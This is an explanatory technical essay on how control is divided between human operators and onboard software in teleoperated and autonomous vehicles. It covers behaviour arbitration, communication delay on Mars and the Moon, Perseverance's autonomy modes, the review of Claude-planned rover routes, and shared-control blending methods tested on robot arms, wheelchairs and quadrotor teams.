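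*Design and Implementation of a Teleautonomous Hummer*, by Bentivegna, Ali and colleagues, describes a full-size Hummer at Georgia Tech with motors fitted to its steering, brake and throttle. The operator clicked a compass direction and a speed on the same kind of on-screen joystick, and an onboard computer converted these into motor commands. The team drove the Hummer through a crowded parking lot, with a second person in the driver's seat for safety. The Hummer had no obstacle avoidance during these tests, so there was no other behaviour to outweigh the operator's command, and the operator had to drive slowly near obstacles. The team left combining the operator's commands with obstacle avoidance for future work.

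Even so, the operator did not have complete control of the Hummer. The steering program would not turn the wheel below one mile an hour, to avoid straining it. The person in the driver's seat could also bypass all the software and overpower the steering motor by hand, because the motor's drive belt was designed to slip. But rough ground could also make the belt slip, and the computer would then have the wrong position for the front wheels and the vehicle would weave about its heading.

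### Voting among behaviours

Adding arrows can produce a direction that none of the behaviours favours. If one behaviour pushes left around a tree and another pushes right, the sum may point at the tree. Julio Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s, avoids this by having behaviours vote on a fixed set of possible turns. Each behaviour gives every turn a score from −1 to +1. A program called the arbiter multiplies each score by the weight of the behaviour that gave it, adds up the results for each turn and picks the turn with the highest total.

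Suppose there is a rock straight ahead, and obstacle avoidance has twice the operator's weight:

| Source | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, weight 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance, weight 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | 1.4 | −1.0 | 1.2 |

The vehicle turns left. The operator's vote to go straight loses, but the operator still decides which side of the rock to pass because obstacle avoidance rates both sides equally.

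STRIPE, the Carnegie Mellon system in which an operator clicks waypoints on a picture, sent steering commands directly to the vehicle's controller when it ran on its own. It could also run as a DAMN behaviour, giving its highest score to the turn the waypoints called for and lower scores to neighbouring turns. A route planner, which would give orders in RCS, could also vote in DAMN and be outvoted by obstacle avoidance. The controller below the arbiter carried out the winning turn. A person could also influence the steering by changing the weights given to each behaviour's votes, and whoever sets those weights has more lasting influence than any voter. Obstacle avoidance has no automatic veto, so other behaviours can outvote it in favour of a dangerous turn unless its weight is high enough.

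### Planner, sequencer and skills

Purely reactive robots respond quickly but are poor at using a map or following a long plan. Hybrid designs put a planner above the reactive behaviours. *Planning to Behave*, by Arkin and MacKenzie, describes Arkin's hybrid, in which a mission planner sets the aims, a navigator draws a route of straight segments and a pilot chooses suitable behaviours for each segment. The behaviours then run without consulting the plan. If they cannot reach the goal, the planner looks for another route, first on the map the robot has built during the drive and then on the one it started with.

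NASA's Johnson Space Center and the contractor TRACLabs used a three-layer design called 3T, which Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues describe in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*. The planner turns a goal into a partly ordered list of tasks. For each task, the sequencer selects a procedure, activates the necessary skills and sets up monitors for the events that should follow. The skills are small programs that run the fast loops between sensors and motors. If an expected event occurs, the sequencer moves to the next step. If not, it can try another method. On a rover, the planner might schedule a visit to an outcrop, the sequencer might try a second approach after the wheels slip on the first, and a skill would hold the speed steady throughout.

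Some systems have only two layers. *Rover Functional Autonomy Development for the Mars Mobile Science Laboratory* (Volpe, 2003) describes CLARAty, a NASA software system with one layer for planning and decisions and another for sensing and control. Its designers wanted to connect planning and execution more closely with hardware control. The operator's options depend less on the number of layers than on whether each layer accepts commands from a person in place of those from software.

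### Entry at any layer on a crewed Mars mission

In the late 1990s, Dorais and colleagues proposed adjustable autonomy for Mars missions, in which a person, another system or the software itself can change how much the software decides while it is running. Crew time would be scarce, so rovers and life-support systems would normally have to run themselves. But astronauts would sometimes want to repair a machine, look at something interesting or deal with a situation the software could not handle. An astronaut might give a rover a new goal, choose its next steps, steer it by joystick or take over only the camera while the rover continued its drive.

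The proposal drew on a working life-support system. In 1997, four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days while 3T managed the flow of oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew, a plant chamber and an incinerator. The software ran for 73 of those days. Engineers could set the strategy themselves in place of the planner, or choose the control actions in place of the sequencer. They could also take over only the oxygen or only the carbon dioxide, reconfigure the gas flow by hand and then return it to automatic control. Their commands passed through the 3T software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active.

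For rovers, however, Dorais and colleagues wanted the software to stop an astronaut from accidentally draining the batteries or overturning the vehicle. To do this, the software must sometimes override manual commands, which the gas system did not do. In their account, the circumstances that allow an override are adjustable, so the designer or user must decide for each case whether the manual command or the safeguard takes priority.

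A human command at any layer also makes it harder for the software to resume its plan. Suppose an astronaut takes over a rover, drives 300 metres off the route, lowers the instrument arm and hands control back. The plan is still based on the rover being on its route with the arm stowed and a fuller battery. Before the rover moves again, the software has to determine where it is, what position the arm is in and how much power is left. It also has to determine which scheduled tasks the astronaut has already done, or it may repeat them or skip one that nobody did.

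In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe a robot arm, running 3T, that maintained a mock experiment bay jointly with a person. The robot could replace a battery, but only the person could remove the protective blanket. By default, the system asked before each basic action whether the human or the robot should do it. The team worried that a person might forget to secure a fastener, or put a tool down at a slightly different angle, and the robot would carry on as if everything were in place.

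The team first relied on periodic camera scans of the whole work area, which were slow. It replaced them with a routine that looked for an item when the robot was about to use it, if some time had passed since the last sighting or an action had just failed. This works well for a tool that has moved, but a loose fastener is harder to detect because it may still be in the right place, and the routine could check an item's condition only in some cases. Dorais and colleagues therefore expected that robots might need additional sensors to monitor what people had done. The required sensing depends partly on how much freedom the human has, since the software has to check for every change a person could make that would affect its next step.

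### A learned model as the route planner

In January 2026, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced that its Mars rover Perseverance had completed two drives along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, a model that can process both text and images. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude ran on Earth and did the work normally done by human route planners, using orbital images and terrain slope data to produce a series of waypoints. On the rover, conventional navigation software still examined the ground ahead and chose the path between waypoints.

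The operators could choose the destination given to the model, and they could inspect and change the waypoints it produced before sending them to the rover. They also ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover first. They could do this because the model produced a list of waypoints, the same kind of plan that people had been writing for the rover. A model that turned camera images directly into wheel commands would give operators no such list to correct, unless its designers added one.

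## Command level and communication delay

A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover while it drives. If an operator saw a rock in a picture and sent a correction at once, the correction would arrive about 40 minutes after the rover took the picture. Operators therefore have to make their decisions about the drive in advance, in commands that the rover can carry out without further help. For the same reason, they had to finish checking Claude's waypoints before Perseverance moved.

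### Steering through a delay

A delay of only a few seconds makes steering difficult. Suppose a rover is one metre to the left of its intended line and the round trip takes four seconds. The operator moves it to the right at half a metre per second and stops correcting when the screen shows it on the line. Because the picture is already old and the command to stop correcting takes time to arrive, the rover keeps moving to the right for four seconds after crossing the line and ends up two metres to the right of it. If the operator corrects in the same way again, the rover ends up two metres to the left, and the overshooting repeats with each correction.

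A more careful operator might correct in proportion to the error, moving the rover sideways at *k* times the distance shown on the screen. In this simplified model, the swings die out only if *k* multiplied by the delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a four-second delay, *k* can be as high as 0.39 per second, so a rover one metre off its line can return at up to 39 centimetres per second. With a 40-minute delay, it can return at no more than about 0.65 millimetres per second. Steering at that rate is stable in theory but far too slow to keep a moving rover away from a rock.

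In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) had people follow a moving target through a delay. The target's motion combined four sine waves, and Adams aimed for results that would apply to driving a ground vehicle remotely. In later experiments, operators drove a real robot vehicle at up to 0.8 metres per second with delays of up to three seconds.

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators of a remote manipulator spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, waited to see the result and then made the next one. This prevents oscillation because the operator never corrects an error that an earlier command is already removing, but it leaves the machine idle during every wait.

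Sheridan and Ferrell measured the cost by asking people to grasp a small block with a remote arm that could move in two directions, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. They found that they could predict the completion time from the person's performance without a delay. In simplified form, the prediction is:

T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

The total time for a task is T₀ + N(d + r), where T₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, N is the number of corrective movements, d is the delay and r is the operator's reaction time, taken as 0.2 seconds. If a task takes ten seconds without a delay and needs four corrections, a delay of 3.2 seconds raises the total to 23.6 seconds. Delay slows precise tasks more because they need more corrections. When three people later used a more flexible arm with a delay of 3.5 seconds, positioning the object took up a larger share of the total time than it did without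 the delay.

Moving and waiting keeps people accurate but takes longer, and their accuracy falls if they can't wait. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, found that people began to move and pause when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. When the experimenters set a pace to prevent this, accuracy fell substantially beyond that delay, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

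### Counting the waits

When a rover's operator has to see the result of each command before choosing the next, the total waiting time is the number of commands multiplied by the round-trip delay. If the rover needs twelve low-level commands to reach a rock and place an instrument on it, and the round trip takes 40 minutes, the operator waits eight hours. A single task-level command for the whole job reduces the wait to 40 minutes. Neither figure includes the time the rover needs to carry out the work.

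The operator could also send all twelve commands at once and wait only 40 minutes, but then couldn't correct errors between commands. A rover that moves five metres per command and starts with a three-degree heading error will be about three metres off to the side after 60 metres. Sending commands in a batch saves time only if the rover can correct such errors itself or they don't matter.

On Mars, the wait for the next planning session can be much longer than the signal delay. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) compares the rover to a driver alone in a desert who gets no more than one phone call a day. If operators can send only one new plan a day, twelve commands that each depend on the result of the previous one take twelve days, even when Mars is close and the signal delay is short. Commands that each cover more of the work would reduce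 that time, while a faster signal would hardly change it.

### From rates to goals

Commands form a ladder, and the vehicle makes more of the decisions at each higher rung:

| Command | Example | What the operator still decides | What passes to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Turn left at five degrees per second | Speed and direction at every moment, and when to stop | How hard to drive each motor |
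| Position | Move to a point three metres ahead | Each stopping point | Speed along the way, and when it has arrived |
| Path | Follow these ten waypoints | The shape of the route | The steering that keeps it on the route |
| Task | Drive to that outcrop and avoid hazards | The destination and any limits | The way around obstacles, and when to try another |
| Goal | Find a layered rock and measure it | What is worth finding | Which rock to choose and how to reach it |

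A higher command level also requires the vehicle to measure more. Under a rate command, the operator judges from the screen how far the rover has gone. Under a position command, the rover has to judge this itself, and it can't rely on counting wheel turns alone because wheels slip. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandy slope on Mars where Perseverance's wheels slipped by more than 94 per cent, so ten metres of wheel motion would have moved it less than 60 centimetres. Perseverance therefore uses visual odometry, which works out the rover's movement from successive camera images, for over 99 per cent of its driving.

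A path command requires the vehicle to correct its steering, but the operator must still find safe ground. With a task-level command, the vehicle must also recognise hazards and compare ways around them. A goal command requires it to recognise what the operator would find interesting, which is harder to define than a safe slope. Higher-level commands can be worthwhile even without a delay. In early tests with a remote arm, programmed commands had an advantage both with a three-second delay and without one.

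Given a high-level command, the vehicle may carry it out in a way the operator would have rejected. Suppose a geologist sends a rover to an outcrop, and the software takes the smoothest route, across a patch of undisturbed dust that the geologist had hoped to photograph. The rover follows its command and arrives safely, but its wheels ruin the patch. An operator giving shorter commands could have seen the wheels approaching the dust and changed the route.

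Miller writes in *The Cost of Computation in Going to Mars* that teleoperated robots do what humans say, while autonomous robots "hopefully" do what humans want. Miller adds that a teleoperated robot can't handle an emergency that develops faster than the communication delay, and an autonomous one can't handle an emergency that its programmer did not anticipate.

Operators can reduce the risk by attaching limits to a command, such as a forbidden area or a maximum slope. Robby, one of the research rovers Miller describes, also predicted its sensor readings before each move of two to ten metres. As it drove, it compared its actual roll and pitch with the prediction, and it had reactions prepared for readings that were too high or too low. These checks help when rough ground tilts the rover unexpectedly, but they would not protect the geologist's dust, because driving across it produces normal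 readings.

The operator also cannot count on stopping an unwanted action partway through. Perseverance covers about 93 metres per hour when it drives autonomously. With a round-trip signal delay of 40 minutes, it would travel about 62 metres before a stop command arrived, even if someone on Earth were watching continuously and responded immediately.

### How people and software divide a drive on Mars

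Human planners choose Perseverance's destination with input from scientists. They normally sketch the route as a series of waypoints, which NASA says are usually no more than 100 metres apart. They can also mark areas the rover must stay inside or avoid. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), the navigation software handles the driving between waypoints. It looks up to 15 metres ahead, checks the terrain under each wheel separately, compares possible routes and steers along the one it selects.

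The planners also choose how much of this software to use on a given drive. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, published the distance driven in each mode up to September 2024:

| Mode | Who chooses the detailed path | What the rover does about a mapped hazard | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full avoidance | Software, within human limits | Drives around it | 75.1% |
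| Guarded | Planners | Stops before it | 0.6% |
| Unguarded, with terrain mapping | Planners | Ignores the map | 15.3% |
| Unguarded, without terrain mapping | Planners | Has no map | 9.2% |

(The published shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent.) NASA's engineers often say that Perseverance has done more than 90 per cent of its driving autonomously. Verma and colleagues count the first three modes towards that figure, including the 15 per cent in which the rover mapped the terrain but followed the path set by humans. The 75 per cent figure is a better measure of who decides, because it covers the driving in which software could choose a way around a hazard. That share had barely changed by December 2025, when Maimone and colleagues put it at 75.28 per cent of more than 42 kilometres.

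Perseverance drives autonomously far more than earlier rovers did. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of its driving has been autonomous, compared with about 6.2 per cent for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. One reason is that Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can analyse the terrain while it drives. Planners therefore lose little time by choosing autonomous driving over a path planned by humans.

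On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the longest distance any Mars rover had covered in a day, and its software avoided hazards for 403 of those metres. The drive took about four hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover Driving Record*. The rover can also continue for several days without new route instructions. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports a drive of 699.9 metres without human review. The one-day record was then 347.7 metres, so the drive must have taken at least three days.

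The division of decisions between operator and software depends heavily on terrain. During a campaign across the crater floor in spring 2022, Perseverance covered more than five kilometres in 24 drives, and its software planned 94.8 per cent of the driving. Two years later, the rover reached rougher ground where the software could not find an acceptable path. The software allowed a maximum tilt of 16 degrees, a cautious limit that engineers had based on another rover's performance in sand. For two months, planners took over and sent the rover only as far as they could see was safe. Those drives averaged about 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for autonomous drives.

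Engineers later changed the limits and parts of the software, and the rover then climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees autonomously. The software had decided how to handle individual rocks and slopes, but only within slope limits that people had set in advance. The stricter these limits are, the more of the driving people have to plan themselves.

Planners sometimes loosen a protection for a single drive. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground with so few visible features that its visual odometry repeatedly failed, which stopped the rover on two drives. For the next drive, the planners disabled the standard response to these failures and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They chose this distance because the rover's mechanical specifications indicated that it could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground was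 also firm, so the rover was unlikely to get stuck. The planners could not watch the drive, but they decided beforehand how long the rover could continue without confirming that it was making progress.

Position errors also limit longer drives. A forbidden area on a map protects the rover only if its estimated position on that map is accurate. According to *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*, avoiding hazards had come to limit the rover's range less than other constraints. On 2 February 2026, Perseverance compared five pairs of its own images with an orbital map and corrected its position without help from Earth. The first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical results, so the rover accepted them. Maimone and colleagues expect this ability to allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan.

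Rovers can also choose some science targets. Curiosity's AEGIS software searches camera images for rocks that match scientists' criteria, then points a laser instrument at one and measures it. In 2017, its developers reported that it had selected the most desired kind of material more than 93 per cent of the time over 2.5 kilometres of driving, compared with an expected 24 per cent without intelligent targeting. This is close to a goal command, but the scientists still define what makes a rock interesting. The 93 per cent measures how well AEGIS applied their definition, not how often a geologist at the site would have noticed something better.

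### Who approved Claude's routes

The two routes that Claude planned in December 2025 changed the division of work on Earth more than on Mars. The communication delay and the level of the commands stayed the same.

JPL's engineers gave Claude information from years of rover driving. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers checked more than 500,000 variables in simulations of the drives.

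NASA's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is true at most of the first version. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the overhead images Claude had used, so the rover drivers divided the route more precisely there. Neither organisation names the person who gave final approval.

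The corridor also shows why a simulation can't replace this review. A simulated rover can reveal invalid commands or dangerous predicted positions, but it can only account for terrain features in its input data. The drivers improved the route because they had looked at different pictures.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that the engineers estimate the model will halve route-planning time, but two drives are too few to test the estimate. Any saving would also depend on how carefully people keep checking the routes. If they stopped looking at ground-level pictures, planning would be faster, but they would probably miss details like the ripples.

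### Driving on the Moon

Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and relays and processing add to the delay. Even if the round trip takes eight seconds, an operator sending twelve successive commands waits only 96 seconds in total, compared with eight hours in the Mars example. Operators can therefore give much shorter commands and look at the result of each before sending the next. Soviet operators teleoperated the Lunokhod rovers on the Moon in the 1970s.

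NASA considered having operators on Earth drive the Lunar Roving Vehicle, the Apollo astronauts' car, after the astronauts left. *Remote Control and Navigation Tests for Application to Long-Range Lunar Surface Exploration* explains that the operators could have continued exploring with power that the vehicle had to keep in reserve while people were aboard. The tests compared stop-and-go driving with driving at the operator's own pace, and measured how far drivers strayed from their course with delays of four and eight seconds.

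NASA's VIPER rover, scheduled for delivery to the Moon in late 2027, is designed to find ice near the lunar south pole. Its operators plan to use a modern form of stop-and-go driving, sending the rover a few metres at a time and examining new images before choosing the next waypoint. Each command specifies a position rather than a rate, so the rover can stop at the waypoint without waiting for a signal from Earth.

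The Lunar Terrain Vehicle, which NASA wants for future astronauts, will also need remote operators when no crew is present. In a simulation in August 2023, operators had about three hours of training for each communication delay. They could limit the vehicle's speed to make the hand controller more sensitive, and a circle on the screen helped them predict where the vehicle might go. All of them drove across six types of terrain with every delay tested. The circle addresses the cause of the swings because operators can steer by the vehicle's likely position instead of its position several seconds ago.

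Even a short delay leaves some decisions to the vehicle. A lunar vehicle moving at one metre per second, with an eight-second round-trip delay, travels eight metres between recording a hazard and receiving the operator's command to stop. If it starts to tip over, only its onboard software can react in time. The operator can still choose almost every short stretch of the route, but needs to leave enough room for the vehicle to stop. Remote drivers of road vehicles have much shorter delays, but their vehicles travel much farther each second.

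## Blending the operator's input with the machine's

When the operator and the onboard software steer at the same time, the system usually arbitrates by taking a weighted average of their commands. This is similar to how Ali and Arkin's robots added vectors, except that the weights always add up to one, so the operator's share can grow only if the software's shrinks.

### The linear rule

Engineers call this method linear blending and write it as:

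u = a·u_h + (1 − a)·u_r

In this formula, u_h is the operator's command, u_r is the command the software would give on its own, and u is the command the vehicle executes. The weight a is the operator's share, between 0 and 1. If the operator commands 10 degrees left, the software commands 20 degrees left, and a is 0.7, the vehicle steers 13 degrees left. The operator teleoperates the vehicle when a is 1, and the software drives alone when a is 0.

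Trautman (2015) observes in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that much of the research on shared control consists of new ways to set this weight. The simplest is to fix it in advance, for example at one half. A designer can also make it depend on nearby obstacles. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues did this in the wheelchair simulator they built for *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, setting the machine's share to e^(−C × clearance). Clearance is the distance to an obstacle on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is a constant. If C were 2, the operator would have 86 per cent of the control at a clearance of 1 but 18 per cent at 0.1.

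The weight can also depend on how confident the software is about the operator's goal, as in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013). They estimated confidence as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero, so the machine helped more as the operator approached a target. According to *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), Dragan and Srinivasa also showed that many methods that seem different are forms of blending, each with a particular choice of weight. For example, a complete takeover by the software is a blend in which the weight a drops from 1 to 0.

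### From the joystick to the motors

Suppose an operator is steering an underwater robot towards a wellhead. The software has two possible targets for the operator, a valve 20 degrees to the left and a hatch 20 degrees to the right, and at first it gives each a probability of one half.

The operator pushes the joystick 10 degrees to the left. To interpret this, the software needs a model of how people steer. Javdani and colleagues used one in which an action becomes exponentially less likely the more it would cost someone pursuing a given goal. Say the model gives this push a likelihood of 0.6 if the operator wants the valve and 0.2 if the operator wants the hatch. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the earlier probability and divides by the total:

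P(valve) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the operator makes the same push again, the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.9. A push straight ahead, which is equally likely under both goals, would leave it unchanged.

The software then calculates that it should steer 20 degrees left to reach the more likely goal. Suppose the designer sets the machine's share of the final command equal to the difference between the two goals' probabilities. After the first push, the difference is 0.5, so the robot steers 15 degrees left. After the second, it is 0.8, so the robot steers 18 degrees left. The thrusters carry out the command, and the cycle starts again with the next joystick reading. Javdani and colleagues ran their cycle 50 times a second.

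The software has to infer the operator's goal from the joystick readings, not from the robot's movement. Otherwise it would treat its own steering towards the valve as evidence that the operator wanted to go there, and its confidence would grow without new information. Javdani and colleagues excluded the machine's actions from the inference for this reason.

Whoever writes the list of goals also has some authority over where the robot goes. If the operator is heading for a crack in the pipe just beyond the valve, and the crack is not on the list, the software still divides all the probability between the valve and the hatch. It may give the valve a probability of 90 per cent, and the operator will then have to steer against its help near the valve.

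### Two safe turns and a collision

Linear blending can produce a direction that neither the operator nor the software chose. For example, a vehicle one metre wide is approaching a two-metre-wide boulder five metres ahead. The operator steers 20 degrees left and the software steers 20 degrees right. Either command alone would take the vehicle safely past, but if they are weighted equally, they average to zero and the vehicle drives straight into the boulder.

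Adjusting the weight does not help much. The vehicle has to steer about 17 degrees to one side to clear the boulder, so any operator's share between roughly 8 and 92 per cent causes a collision. Trautman points out that similar shares for the operator and the machine are unsafe, a large share for the machine overrides an operator whose choice was safe, and a large share for the operator provides almost no assistance.

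Trautman attributes the problem to the machine planning a single best path without considering the operator's. The arbitration then averages the two paths without checking whether the result is safe. He also objects to designs that use the operator's input to choose the machine's goal and then mix it into the command, because this counts the same evidence twice.

His alternative is to choose the operator's likely path and the machine's path together. The software keeps several possible paths and scores each by how safe and efficient it is and by how closely it agrees with what the operator seems to want. In a simplified version, the score is:

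score = planner's rating × e^(−(h − r)² / 2γ)

Here h is where the operator is heading, r is where the candidate path leads, and γ sets how much the two can differ before the path's score drops sharply. Suppose the planner rates a path two metres to the right of the boulder's centre at 0.6 and one two metres to the left at 0.4. The operator is heading 1.8 metres to the left, and γ is 2. The left path scores about 0.40 and the right path about 0.02, so the vehicle goes left. The planner rated the right path slightly higher, but its rating for the left path was high enough to count as safe, and the operator chose the left. A path through the boulder would have a rating near zero, so the vehicle would not take it however closely it matched the operator's heading.

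Trautman proved that linear blending is a special case of this method. If the operator and the machine each have one plan, with some uncertainty around it, the best joint choice is a weighted average. This result doesn't hold when there are several good paths, as there are around almost any obstacle. He ran no experiments and acknowledged that the method's practical value remained an open question. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which presents a shared-control framework for navigation, still describes the main challenge in planning as coordinating with a user who might take any of several paths.

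### Helping before the goal is certain

Javdani and colleagues accept Trautman's objection and add another. Most blending systems give the operator no help until they can predict a single goal with confidence, which may happen only when the operator has nearly reached it. Yet some movements are useful whichever goal the operator has.

Their method, first published in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), treats the goal as uncertain throughout. For each possible movement, the software estimates the remaining cost of reaching every goal, multiplies each cost by the goal's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the movement with the lowest expected cost. For the underwater robot, the costs might be these, in seconds:

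| Robot's next movement | If the goal is the valve | If the goal is the hatch | Expected, at 50% valve | Expected, at 90% valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 30 | 38 | 34 | 30.8 |
| Straight ahead | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Right | 38 | 30 | 34 | 37.2 |

When both goals are equally likely, the robot moves straight ahead, which brings it closer to both. Once the valve becomes likely enough, it turns left. The calculation uses a shortcut called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the software will learn the true goal after the next step. The software therefore never moves just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the operator keeps supplying information through the joystick.

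The method can avoid Trautman's collision if its cost function penalizes collisions and is applied to the movement the vehicle will actually make. But the cost function in the experiments depended only on the distance to the target, so they tested assistance under uncertainty but not the boulder problem.

In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to guide a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped every object once with the new method and once with a blending method based on Dragan and Srinivasa's. People were faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less, but they felt more in control with blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), where 4 was neutral. With so few people, that preference was not statistically significant.

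This surprised Javdani and colleagues, because earlier studies, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, had found that people were more satisfied when help let them finish faster, even if they gave up some control. One participant conceded that the new method was a little faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some participants who preferred the new method had learned to let the arm move mostly on its own and to push only when it needed correcting. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm's movements, which suggests that the software approached the objects in a way they would not have chosen.

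For a harder second experiment, the researchers recruited 23 people to position a fork above one of three bites of food using a joystick. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, the new method and full autonomy, in which the software chose the bite.

Here people were faster and more successful with the new method than with blending, and they ranked the new method higher. Blending did not significantly improve speed or success over direct teleoperation. For 69 per cent of the time, the blending system's goal predictor was not confident enough to help. The hardest part of the task was turning the fork to point downwards at the beginning. People had usually done this themselves by the time the help arrived, so the timing of the help seems to have mattered more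 than its strength.

Full autonomy was the fastest method and direct teleoperation the slowest, but on average people ranked full autonomy lower. This difference was not significant either. Several people complained that full autonomy did not let them choose their bite. People can therefore prefer less help even when more help improves their measured performance, particularly if the help takes away a choice they care about. The new method sometimes took away a choice too, because when the camera had misjudged the position of a bite, the software kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

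The experiment also recorded what people blamed for missed bites. Of eight people who missed a bite under full autonomy, five criticised the algorithm. Of 19 who missed one under direct teleoperation, only two criticised their own performance, and others blamed the system, the joystick or their viewpoint. But under shared control, people did not blame the system for the algorithm's mistakes. If vehicle operators behave the same way, shared control could make software faults harder to discover from their reports.

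### Wheelchairs as a test of blending

Javdani and colleagues tested robot arms. An arm over a table can usually stop without consequences and has a short list of objects to reach for, whereas a vehicle has momentum and its operator may be heading for a place that isn't on any list. The most comparable studies use powered wheelchairs, in which the operator rides on the vehicle.

*Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reports that Trautman's method was safer than linear blending, particularly for novices. Ezeh and colleagues then compared the methods with an improved planner. Thirteen people without disabilities sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a simulated one along a corridor with several tight places, across an open space and through a narrow doorway. They used a joystick, a set of switches around the head, and a switch operated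 by sipping and puffing air. The analysis covers the ten who managed to finish with the sip-and-puff switch. The average numbers of collisions were:

| Interface | No assistance | Linear blending | Trautman's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Head switches | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both methods greatly reduced collisions when participants used the two difficult interfaces, but neither helped significantly with the joystick. Ezeh and colleagues concluded that the methods performed similarly overall. Participants generally preferred linear blending with the head switches, perhaps because it restricted their movement less.

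This result is weaker than Trautman's proof might suggest. The linear blend gave the planner's input a very high weight near obstacles, so the two inputs probably seldom had equal weight where that would have been dangerous. The planner also aimed for a point one metre away in the direction the person was steering, so it had little reason to favour the opposite side of an obstacle from the person. The test may therefore rarely have produced the conflict that makes averaging fail.

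Trautman's method still had collisions, although in theory it executes only commands that the planner considers safe. Choosing a command jointly avoids bad averages of the operator's and planner's inputs, but it cannot correct a map that is too coarse, and the planner's map divided the corridor into squares about as large as the clearance the wheelchair needed in tight places.

### Feeling the machine through the controls

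Linear blending in software can leave the operator unsure of what the vehicle is doing. If the driver turns the wheel 20 degrees left and the computer averages this with its own command of 20 degrees right, the vehicle goes straight while the wheel is turned left. Haptic shared control avoids this by combining the inputs at the steering wheel, as a lane-keeping motor does. The vehicle follows the wheel's position, and the driver can feel which way the motor is pushing and give way or resist.

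A simple model treats the driver's arms and the motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards a preferred angle. If friction and the forces from the tyres are small, the wheel settles at:

θ = (k_h·θ_h + k_r·θ_r) / (k_h + k_r)

Here θ_h and θ_r are the angles towards which the driver and the motor pull the wheel, and k_h and k_r are the stiffnesses of the two springs. This is the linear rule again, with the operator's share equal to k_h / (k_h + k_r). If the driver pulls towards 20 degrees left, the motor pulls towards 20 degrees right, and both are equally stiff, the wheel points straight at the boulder, as it did when the blending was done in software.

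The driver can change the weight immediately, without a menu or a button. Tensing the arms to three times the motor's stiffness brings the wheel to 10 degrees left, and pushing harder turns it further. The motor's maximum force determines whether the driver can always overpower it. In the Georgia Tech Hummer, the slipping drive belt ensured that the driver could. A stronger motor could keep a drowsy driver in the lane, but it could also stop an alert driver from swerving to avoid a child.

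A remote operator has no mechanical connection to the wheels, so the hand controller has to use data to generate the forces the operator feels. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, tested this kind of feedback with 20 people steering simulated teams of quadrotors (small four-rotor aircraft). Onboard software kept the quadrotors within sensing and communication range of each other. The hand controller pushed back in proportion to the forces the software used to hold the team together, so the operator could feel when a command was straining the links between the quadrotors.

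The benefit of force feedback depended on what the operator was steering. When people steered one leader and the others followed, force feedback made them faster. When they steered the centre of the whole team, they found the controls more intuitive and explored a larger area. With a third method, in which a virtual point pulled on several selected aircraft, people felt more effective but did not finish significantly faster. Any such system also depends on the communication link, because with a delay of several seconds the operator might feel a conflict only after it had ended.

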